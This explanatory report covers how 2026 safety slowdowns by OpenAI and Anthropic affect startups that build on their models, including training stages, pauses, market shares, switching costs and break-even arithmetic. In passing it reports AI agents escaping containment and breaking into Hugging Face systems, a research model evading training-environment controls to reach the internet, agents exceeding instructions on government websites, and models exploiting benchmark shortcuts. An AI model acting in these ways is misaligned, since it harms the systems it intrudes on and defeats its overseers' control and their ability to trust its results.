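# How a safety-motivated slowdown by frontier AI developers affects the startups that build on their models

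## What it means for AI developers to slow down, and what they have slowed so far

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and thousands of startups sell products that run on their models. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or paused parts of their training for safety reasons, and the heads of rival laboratories publicly agreed that the industry as a whole should slow down. Startups that depend on these models have an interest in knowing exactly what the developers have slowed and whether any of it affects paying customers.

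A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A *developer* is a company that trains frontier models, and it is also a *provider* when it sells access to them. *Startup* here means a young company whose product runs on a model that another company trained. A *slowdown* is a deliberate reduction in the rate at which developers make their models more capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), by August the frontier companies had settled on a milder word for this, "pacing," and published a joint letter, Pacing the Frontier.

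### From training run to rented model

A new model begins with pretraining. The developer feeds a very large body of text and other data through a neural network, on many thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. This process adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting what comes next in the data. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is hard to direct.

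Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* defines this as training by trial and error, with rewards for the outcomes the developer wants. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour what scored well. Much of what customers pay for in a coding assistant comes from this stage, and so does much of the risk, because the model is already using tools and running code while its safety training is unfinished. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) places frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk work because they can connect models with advanced abilities to sensitive systems and outside networks.

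Developers test a model during and after training. Staff and outside experts measure what it can do and try to make it misbehave, and the developer compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose top level is "Critical". The developer's own staff generally use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards at each stage.

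The startup becomes involved only at external deployment. It connects its software to the provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model. When a user of the startup's product asks for something, the software sends the provider a request with the name of a model and the text to process. The provider runs the model on its own computers, without giving the startup a copy, and returns the answer. It charges by the amount of text sent and returned. If a better model goes on sale, the startup can often switch by changing the name in the request and then checking that its product still works. It cannot use a model that the provider has trained but not released.

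These stages overlap across models. A developer can pretrain one model while it puts another through RL, and it can train a model already on sale further and release it as a new version. So pausing one stage does not necessarily delay the next release.

### The points at which a developer can slow down

A developer can hold back at any of these stages, and startups would feel the effect much sooner at some stages than at others. Nobody has measured these delays, so the estimates below are inferred from the order of the stages.

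| Kind of slowdown | What the developer does | What a startup notices | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Starts or continues a training run later than planned | Nothing at first, then perhaps a later or weaker next model | Weeks, if the delay hits RL shortly before release; many months, if it hits pretraining |
| Limit on internal use | Keeps its own staff or research systems from using a model for some work | Nothing directly; the developer's research may go slower | Late, and hard to trace to its cause |
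| Release hold | Finishes a model and does not sell access to it | An expected model fails to appear | From the expected release date |
| Restricted release | Gives access only to approved customers, or reserves some abilities for them | An application form, or refusals where others get answers | On release day |
| Withdrawal | Stops selling a model already in use | The product stops working unless the startup moves it to another model | At once, or when a notice period ends |

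A training delay postpones a model's release to customers by the same amount only if all the later work takes as long as planned. If pretraining starts six weeks late, for example, the release will also be six weeks late unless the developer makes up time with more chips or a shorter reinforcement learning stage. The release could slip further if the safety problem that caused the delay reappears in testing. If the postponed run was for a model two generations away, the next release is not delayed.

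None of this amounts to stopping AI development, as the people calling for a slower pace have said explicitly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. It means that companies take adequate time to safeguard their models and align them, or make them act as their makers intend, and that outside evaluators confirm this work. He expected progress to keep seeming fast. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president,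 Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A startup that takes "slowdown" to mean that models will stop improving has misread both companies.

Models can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disappointing performance or chips and data centres that aren't ready. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its large Behemoth model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Either kind of delay leaves a startup without the model it was waiting for. But a developer with a weak model will sell it as soon as it performs well enough, whereas a safety delay lasts until the safeguards pass, however good the model already is.

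Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for which kind of delay they are seeing, and a company with a disappointing model has a reason to call the delay caution. That suspicion does not fit OpenAI's Astra, the model at the centre of the events of August, very well. OpenAI published results for Astra, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and within weeks announced that it would release the model soon. Anthropic later delayed a model that did not yet exist, so it had no results to publish, and outsiders have only Amodei's account of the reasons. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in each company with access like an employee's, which he described as the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

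### August: OpenAI and Astra

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided item by item which of the remaining work could resume.

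A second cause arrived within weeks, on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) explained that a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets from a general goal. Every earlier OpenAI model had been one level lower. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) treated this as a slower release as well as slower development. It also reported that OpenAI staff at the Black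 Hat security conference that week had described a slowdown in testing while the company upgraded its security practices.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and gathered more evidence of alignment. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until the company could move them into more secure environments, giving priority to safety and alignment work. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns.

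OpenAI described the two-week training pause in the past tense, so at least part of it had passed before the company announced it. Customers of its API probably saw no sign of the pause in their own products during that time.

OpenAI's explanations differ somewhat. In its written account, it cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, and added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the matter more urgent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but acknowledged that the incident had underlined the urgency. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had already planned much of the work and the incident moved it up. Either way, its stated principle was that standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing and testing more capable models.

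On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. It reported the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but did not say how long the release was delayed. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, and it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

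Anthropic did not follow at this point. According to Axios, its position in August was that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. By then, both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing certain releases, but Axios observed that neither was stopping.

### September: agreement in public, then a second pause

In the first of his two essays, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities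 could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. He said every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it, since milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thought that even one or two extra years of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators; common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it committed to doing so, but embedding evaluators does not by itself slow development.

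The endorsements came the same day the essay appeared. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed it within an hour, Altman at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, at seven in the evening. Musk's endorsement was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Hassabis agreed with the direction but wrote that the details needed working through. The endorsements are weaker evidence of what startups should expect than they first seemed, because the four competitors had agreed only to a sentence, with no dates and no shared definition of "slow". Berkowitz himself wondered whether they meant the same thing by it. The pauses and delays on record, both before and after that day, come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

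OpenAI's second pause followed within two weeks. On 20 September, one of its internal research models got around the controls on a restricted training environment and reached the internet. On 25 September, the company disclosed several other incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Within hours, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluations, and any running of the most capable models with tools. It was broader than the two-week RL pause because it included testing and much of OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI planned to start a new training run, with further work on alignment, rather than resume training the model involved.

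OpenAI's condition for resuming training was open-ended. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted the company as saying that it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and reported that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it built stronger containment and resumed frontier training within it. OpenAI distinguished these research settings from the ones in which customers use its released models.

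### November: Anthropic postpones a pretraining run

Anthropic followed on 30 November, putting off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The run had been due to start in November, so the delay is at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported Amodei's explanation that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei called the step proactive and said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. He also announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research on its successors.

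Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's pauses in more than length. OpenAI interrupted work already under way, mostly RL and testing, which come late in development, after something had gone wrong or a test result had crossed a threshold. Anthropic postponed the first stage of a model it had not begun, and named the earliest month in which it would start.

Landymore's article also shows how easily the kinds of slowdown are confused. It opens with Anthropic "holding off releasing its next model", which would be a release hold, but several paragraphs later it correctly describes a delay to pretraining. The difference matters a lot to a startup, because a release hold keeps back an existing model that the startup might have used this month, while the delay Anthropic announced concerns a model that has not been trained.

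### What customers could buy in the meantime

Developers kept releasing new models throughout these months. By 1 September, less than four weeks after it first restricted work on Astra, OpenAI had judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release and planned to make it available soon. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had been due to start pretraining the successor it then postponed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, when the research institute Epoch AI compared it with Fable 5.2. That was less than eight weeks after OpenAI announced a halt to training its latest models.

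The overlap between stages explains most of this. Astra already existed in August, so pausing some of its training and testing could delay buyers by weeks at most. The run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for later versions. If GPT-6.2 Astra came out of that run, customers still had it before the end of November. They might have had it sooner without the pauses, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much sooner, because the company published no schedule. The steady run of releases therefore does not prove that the slowdowns caused customers no delay.

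The change customers could notice directly was in the terms on which Astra went on sale. OpenAI at first gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with access for other defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) put the number of partners at a handful, even though OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic has divided its range in a similar way. Axios reported that in June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Anthropic announced in November that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with Fable 5.2 on general sale with strong safeguards and Mythos 5.2 open to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

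Astra's safeguards also affected customers who had no interest in hacking. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that the safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately intended. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A startup whose agent works for hours on a customer's behalf would have to build its own way to recover or explain to the customer why the job ended halfway. OpenAI was describing what it expected, so we can't tell from the warning how often tasks have actually stopped. Even so, this is the most concrete effect on API customers that either company attributed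 to its safety measures in these months.

It is too early for Anthropic's postponed run to have had any visible effect. If pretraining starts in January, the model will still need RL, testing and internal use before it goes on sale. Even on the original schedule, it was very unlikely to go on sale in 2026.

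## How startups depend on a few model providers

When a developer postpones its next model, the startups that pay to use its current models keep what they already have and lose only an improvement they may have been counting on. How much that hurts depends on what each startup needs from its provider.

Here, a startup counts as dependent on a provider if a change in what that provider supplies would make the startup's product worse, more expensive or unusable, and the startup couldn't quickly replace that supply at a similar cost. A startup can be dependent in five ways, and a slowdown mainly affects one of them.

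### Five forms of dependence

At the most basic level, a startup needs the provider to keep accepting its requests. It can lose access if the provider closes its account, obeys a government order or retires the model, which it usually does after a notice period.

A startup also depends on its provider's prices. If it charges its own customers a flat monthly fee but pays its provider for every token (a piece of text about the size of a short word), it bears any price rise itself. Bratton reported in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that costs for Anthropic's customers had surged as the company moved to usage-based pricing. But SaaStr (2026), a publication for founders of business-software companies, reports that 84% of AI product companies that charge by consumption pass on at least part of their token bill.

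Capacity is a separate problem, because a provider can honour the agreed price and still reject requests. Providers set rate limits, which cap how much each customer can send in a given time, and reject anything above them. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring software company Datadog, draws on records from more than a thousand of its customers. In February 2026, 5% of their calls to models failed, and rate limits caused 60% of the failures. In March only 2% failed, but rate limits still caused almost a third of the failures, or nearly 8.4 million.

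Startups also come to rely on one model's behaviour. Datadog notes that the same prompts and tools can produce different results on different models, so a product tuned to one model may work less well with another that is just as capable. Many teams prefer not to switch. GPT-4o was still the most common model in Datadog's records for March 2026, although OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT.

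The fifth form is dependence on future improvements, when a startup's plans require something that no current model does reliably or cheaply enough. *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026) describes AI startups that spend more on serving each customer than the customer pays, and are betting that cheaper models will eventually make them profitable. Monasterio is a founder who runs an AI company, and the article is an opinion piece about his competitors.

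Suppose a startup sells a software agent that checks supplier invoices. It has a two-year contract with its model provider at a fixed price, with reserved capacity and a guarantee that its current model will stay available. It also has a tested backup at a second provider. The agent finishes 70% of invoices without help, and staff do the rest. The business plan assumes 90% by next summer, because each new model so far has raised the figure. If both providers slow down, the startup will still be paying staff to check 30% of invoices, even if the providers honour their contracts. Providers can commit to a price or a notice period, but they can hardly guarantee how good a model will be before they have trained it.

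A startup in the opposite position sells something that today's models already do well, has no long-term contract, and relies on one provider. It could go out of business if that provider closed its account or raised prices, yet a six-month delay to the next model might do it no harm. The delay might even help, since the startup would have fewer new models to test.

A slowdown can still affect the other four forms indirectly. For instance, if customers leave a lagging provider for its rival, the rival may run short of capacity or have less reason to discount. This is an inference, but there is some direct evidence of worry about the slowdown itself. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had unsettled some of the startups that buy from them. The pledges did not take away anything those startups had already bought.

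### How concentrated supply is

*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published on 3 November by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore receive 86% of this spending between them, and Google's share brings the total to 95%.

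Menlo based its report on a survey that the polling firm Morning Consult ran between 8 and 26 September, according to a Chinese newspaper article (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026). The respondents were roughly 400 decision-makers at US enterprises who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending (SaaStr, *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year*, 2026). Menlo has an interest in the result because it has invested in Anthropic over several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025). Menlo's website congratulates Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners at Menlo Ventures".

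In January 2026, Wang, Kahl and Xu reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* on a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with a stake in OpenAI. The firm surveyed 100 executives at large companies, all with revenue of at least $500 million. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models. Wang, Kahl and Xu disclosed the firm's stake, said the sample was not random, and warned that shares among startups might look very different.

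Each investor found a company it had invested in to be in the lead, which is a reason for caution. But the two surveys were eight months apart, and Wang and colleagues themselves found Anthropic gaining faster than any other frontier developer. Both rankings could have been right when the surveys were done.

Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can count its customers' payments to model providers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for October. The figures include any company that pays a provider, even one that only buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff.

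The survey that comes closest to covering startups is the *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), for which the investment firm ICONIQ questioned more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. Some of those companies have revenue above $500 million, so not all of them are startups. ICONIQ states in its disclaimer that its conflicts of interest "may be significant".

| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
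|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of enterprise API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of Ramp's business customers that pay each provider | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| ICONIQ's survey, via SaaStr, second quarter of 2026 | Share of AI product companies that use each provider | 81% | 71% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of large companies' spending on models | Not given | About 56% | Not given |

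None of these sources reports startups' API spending separately. It is probably also concentrated, since the companies in ICONIQ's survey mostly name the same providers. Kharazian adds that 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's business customers comes from 1% of those customers, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. So some startups are among the providers' most valuable customers, while most small firms bring them little revenue.

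The ranking also changes with the type of product. In Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a separate survey from July, Microsoft Copilot was the AI platform most often approved for use at the largest companies, at 73%, compared with 20% for Claude. These approvals are weak evidence of whose models run inside startups' products.

### How many startups use several providers

Most companies that build AI products use more than one provider, although the exact number is uncertain. ICONIQ reports an average of about 3.3 models per company, but SaaStr, summarising the same survey, calls them providers. The two counts can differ because a company's three models could all come from OpenAI. The shares of the three largest providers in the table (81%, 71% and 50%) add up to 202%, so the average company in the survey uses about two of them.

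Ramp's payment data also suggest that many businesses use more than one provider. Kharazian found that 56.8% of Ramp's business customers pay for AI of any kind. Since 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, at least 28.6% pay both, which is half of those that pay for AI. Datadog found that more than 70% of organisations in its data use three or more models, and Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies use or are testing three or more model families.

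These figures probably overstate how many startups could do without their main provider. Datadog describes teams that give simple work such as tagging to a small, cheap model and save a frontier model for the hard parts. If such a startup buys the small model from Google and the large one from Anthropic, it has two providers and depends on both. A real backup would be a second model that has passed the startup's tests on the same work, and none of these surveys included a question about that.

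### What it costs to switch

The *switching cost* is what a startup spends and loses when it moves its product from one model to another. Changing the model's name in the software takes minutes. The rest of the work usually happens in this order.

1. Engineers rewrite the prompts and tools. A product sends the model a long set of standing instructions with each request: what to do, what to avoid, and how to use each tool. In Datadog's data these make up 69% of all the text that customers send to models. Engineers have often adjusted them over months to suit one model's habits.
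2. The startup re-runs its evaluations, which are test cases with known good answers. Each batch of failures sends the engineers back to the prompts. A startup without a good test set has to build one or wait for complaints, and waiting seems to be common: 67% of the companies in ICONIQ's survey catch quality problems through user feedback.
3. Someone renegotiates the contracts. Large buyers get discounts in return for a promise to spend a certain amount, so a startup that leaves early may have to pay for tokens it no longer wants.
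4. Customers approve the change. A new provider will be handling their data, and a bank or hospital may want its security staff and lawyers to look at it first. In Morning Consult's July survey, 75% of decision-makers at the largest companies called security, privacy and data handling very important in choosing an AI platform, and 73% said so of legal and compliance requirements.

Startups can switch model providers quickly. Replit, which makes an AI coding app, moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026. The code changes took only hours, and switching its products took a few days, according to *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The Information. Replit had spent longer negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic.

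Wang and colleagues, however, say that switching costs are rising, and mention companies that keep older OpenAI models because these "work well enough". Both accounts are plausible. A coding company can quickly find out whether a new model is good enough because software can run the code and check whether it works, whereas a startup that drafts medical letters needs people to read them. Replit also had an unusually strong reason to hurry, since OpenAI was offering more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year.

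Whether a startup saves money by switching providers during a slowdown depends on how long it expects its current provider to lag. As a hypothetical example, suppose switching costs $300,000, and staying costs $60,000 a month in cancelled subscriptions and extra staff time. Staying for five months would cost $300,000, the same as switching, so switching saves money only if the startup expects the lag to last more than five months.

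This assumes that the losses stop on the day the startup decides to move. If the move takes a month, the startup loses another $60,000 and the break-even point rises to six months. If it later returns to its old provider and pays another $300,000, the break-even point for the round trip is eleven months.

Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks is well short of any of these. Even if it delayed the release by the whole six weeks and a rival had a better model throughout, this startup would lose about $90,000 by waiting, so it should stay. A startup that already keeps a tested backup might be able to switch for $30,000, in which case two weeks of lag would be enough to justify the move.

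Switching providers also helps a startup only if another provider has a better model. If every developer slows down by the same amount, switching won't help, however little it costs.

### What past interruptions exposed

Providers have interrupted access several times for reasons other than a slowdown. The three cases below show which forms of dependence can hurt a startup at short notice.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3.x models. Windsurf, an AI coding tool, had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Other companies that host Claude could supply some capacity, but not enough. Windsurf stopped offering the models directly to free users, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its product. According to The Decoder's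 *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and he also cited limited computing resources.

Windsurf survived losing the older models because it had substitutes, but it also lacked the newest one. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf had no direct access to Claude 4 at launch, while rival coding tools such as Cursor did. Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 by 16 July, about six weeks after the cutoff became public. Of these cases, this wait is the closest to what a startup would experience in a slowdown. The large difference is that Anthropic had finished the model and was selling it to Windsurf's competitors, whereas a training delay keeps a model from all of them.

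On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled both for every user. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, reported that Anthropic regarded the order as a misunderstanding over a narrow technical vulnerability, and that European customers had no warning and no way to appeal. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told her that almost nobody had taken the possibility of such a cutoff seriously until then.

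Good relations with the provider did not protect startups in this case. A second American provider would have kept a startup running that week, since the order named only Anthropic's models, but the same government could have restricted both. The order did not cover older Claude models, so the exposed startups were those that had rebuilt their products around the newest one.

The third case concerned price. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' AI agents from running them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*). The models stayed on sale and worked as before. But if a startup's agent appealed to customers because they could run it on a subscription they already had, it now cost them more to use.

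### The hold-up problem

A business built around one supplier risks what economists call a *hold-up*. The buyer makes an investment that is worth much less with any other supplier, and the supplier then worsens the terms, knowing that the buyer would lose money by leaving. In the example above, a provider could charge the startup up to $300,000 more in total than a rival would (for example, $25,000 a month for a year) before leaving became worthwhile. A buyer who expects this will invest less in the relationship or pay to keep a second supplier ready.

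Anthropic's treatment of its large customers has some of these features. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic taking a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they committed to buy. According to Parekh, the discount is around 15% and ends as soon as the customer reaches the limit in its contract. Each further token then costs about 18% more (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18). OpenAI gives its customers the rest of that month and the following month to negotiate. Anthropic's policy is a mild hold-up at most, since the customer agreed to the limit when it signed the contract. The pressure is greater on a startup whose provider has also begun to compete with it.

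Competition, however, limits each provider's power over startups. Replit left Anthropic because Anthropic would not renew a discount unless Replit promised to spend more. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, bought mostly from Anthropic in the spring and mostly from OpenAI by October. OpenAI has also halved the price of its new models for customers who reach them through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. The average price per token that Kharazian tracks fell 21% in one month. He expects SpaceXAI, which 6.3% of Ramp's customers now pay, to push prices down further.

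The reply is convincing on price, at least for now. It is weaker for startups that can't switch in a few days, and Parekh points out that OpenAI is offering discounts while its margins are already negative, so the discounts may not last. Smaller buyers do get some help. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, received free credits from OpenAI and from a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI. But a startup spending a few thousand dollars a month has much less bargaining power than Replit.

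Competition between providers also helps a startup less when it needs a better model than when it needs a lower price. OpenAI can cut its prices at any time to attract Anthropic's customers, but it can offer them a more capable model only if it has trained one and is willing to release it.

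## What later models would do to different kinds of startups

Suppose a founder can't sell her product until a better model arrives, and every provider is late. Cases like hers lie behind the claim that a slowdown hurts startups, which depends on four premises:

1. The product needs a better model than any now on sale.
2. A delay in training also delays the models that startups can buy.
3. Nothing else fills the gap.
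4. The startup loses more from the delay than it gains.

For many startups, at least one of these is false.

### Which products need a better model

Many products run on older models, as Datadog's records showed, so the effect of a delay on a startup depends on what is limiting it.

| What limits the startup | Example | Probable effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| No current model does the job reliably or cheaply enough | An agent that completes customs paperwork without help | Harm: the startup keeps paying its staff while revenue waits |
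| Finding customers; current models already do the job | A tool that summarises sales calls | Small either way: less re-testing, but perhaps higher model prices for longer |
| The next model could make the product redundant | A contract-review assistant with no data of its own | Help, unless the developer uses the time to build a rival product |
| Demand for testing, security or oversight of AI | A company that audits other companies' agents | Help if developers and their customers buy more checks; harm if the startup needs the newest models itself |

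This sorting is an inference from how such businesses make money. Nobody has counted how many startups belong in each row, and some belong in two. For example, a developer could easily replace some of the startups that Monasterio describes as betting on cheaper models. A delay postpones both the cheaper models these startups need and the risk that a developer replaces them.

Startups waiting for an ability that models still lack have the clearest case against a slowdown. Cahn (2026), an early-stage investor, wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* at the end of November that AI had become really good at hardware engineering. He had just seen a demonstration that reminded him of the first AI coding demo he saw, in early 2024. A startup that set out a year ago to automate hardware design would probably have spent much of that year paying engineers while it had little to sell, and each extra week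 of waiting would have cost it another week's payroll. But its direct competitors would have been waiting for the same models, so it would have lost time and money without falling behind them.

A delay matters less to a startup whose product already works. Its engineers avoid some re-testing, but the startup can end up paying more for older models if providers would have cut their prices when releasing a new one. It may also miss a chance to take customers from larger software companies, since a small team can often rebuild its product around a new model faster than a large company can.

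Startups that fear the next model should, in theory, welcome a delay. Monasterio writes that a frontier model could rebuild some startups' products from a single prompt, if not today then within six months, so six more weeks would help their founders. But a developer can also replace its customers' products without a new model. In late January, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, including one for contract review and other legal tasks. Plugins package instructions and connections to other software for an existing model. Monasterio cites a Bloomberg estimate that software, financial services and asset management companies lost roughly $285 billion in market value within days of the release.

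A slowdown in training could make this competition worse. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argued that developers may sincerely want a slower pace, but that it would also help them strategically by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that advancing models create. An overhang in AI is usually a gap between what exists and what people use. If developers close that gap by building more products on their existing models, they will move into their customers' markets. Anthropic has a strong reason to do so whatever happens to its training schedule. Monasterio points to about $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, which the company can meet only by growing quickly.

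Investors may, however, have exaggerated how soon developers would displace software companies. *SaaS Survived the SaaSpocalypse, Amodei Pitches a Three-Step AI Safety Plan* (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026) summarises an index from the payments company Stripe that tracks revenue at 72,000 businesses selling software by subscription. Enterprise software companies lost about $1 trillion in public market value in February, yet by September revenue in Stripe's index was growing by more than 30% a year, and growth was accelerating fastest at the youngest companies. An average over 72,000 businesses can hide many failures, and most of these companies are not AI startups in the sense used here. Still, their combined revenue did not yet show any sign that later models were about to make large numbers of young software companies redundant.

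A slowdown helps companies that sell testing or oversight if developers use the time to buy from them. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. These requirements would give outside testers more customers, but the legislation is only an outline and far from becoming law. Startups also may not get much of the work, since METR, the only evaluator Amodei named as an example in September, is a non-profit.

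Testers can still find problems in existing models. Dominguez and Tottman describe audits of three benchmarks in which models increasingly searched for the answers or exploited shortcuts. One model's score on a biology benchmark fell from 88.8% to 71.7%, and another model tried to exploit a well-known software benchmark on 89.4% of its tasks. A company that depends on an agent's work would want to know about this behavior as much before the next release as after it.

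Security startups are in a more awkward position because the newest models are also their tools. When OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to only a handful of partners, a security startup outside that group had to compete with companies that could use them. A training delay that affected every company equally might have harmed that startup less.

### When a small improvement decides whether a product is viable

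A slightly better model can be much more reliable on long tasks, because errors accumulate. If an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. Raising *p* from 95% to 98% therefore raises the chance of completing the task from about 36% to about 67%.

Suppose the customs startup charges $10 per file and pays $2 in model fees for each attempt. Whenever the agent fails, an employee has to find the mistake and finish the file, which costs another $15. The startup's average profit per file is then $10 − $2 − $15 × (1 − *p*²⁰).

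| Success at each step | Files completed without help | Profit or loss per file |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | −$1.62 |
| 96% | 44% | −$0.37 |
| 97% | 54% | $1.16 |
| 98% | 67% | $3.01 |
| 99% | 82% | $5.27 |

The startup breaks even when the agent completes about 47% of files, which requires a success rate of roughly 96.3% per step. Below that, every new customer adds to its losses.

Whether a startup survives a six-week delay depends on how far it is from breaking even and how much cash it has. If the failure rate per step would fall from 5% to 2% over a year, by the same proportion each week, the startup would break even after 16 or 17 weeks without the delay and 22 or 23 weeks with it. With enough cash for 20 weeks, it would run out of money because of the delay. With enough for a year, it would survive but lose money for six more weeks.

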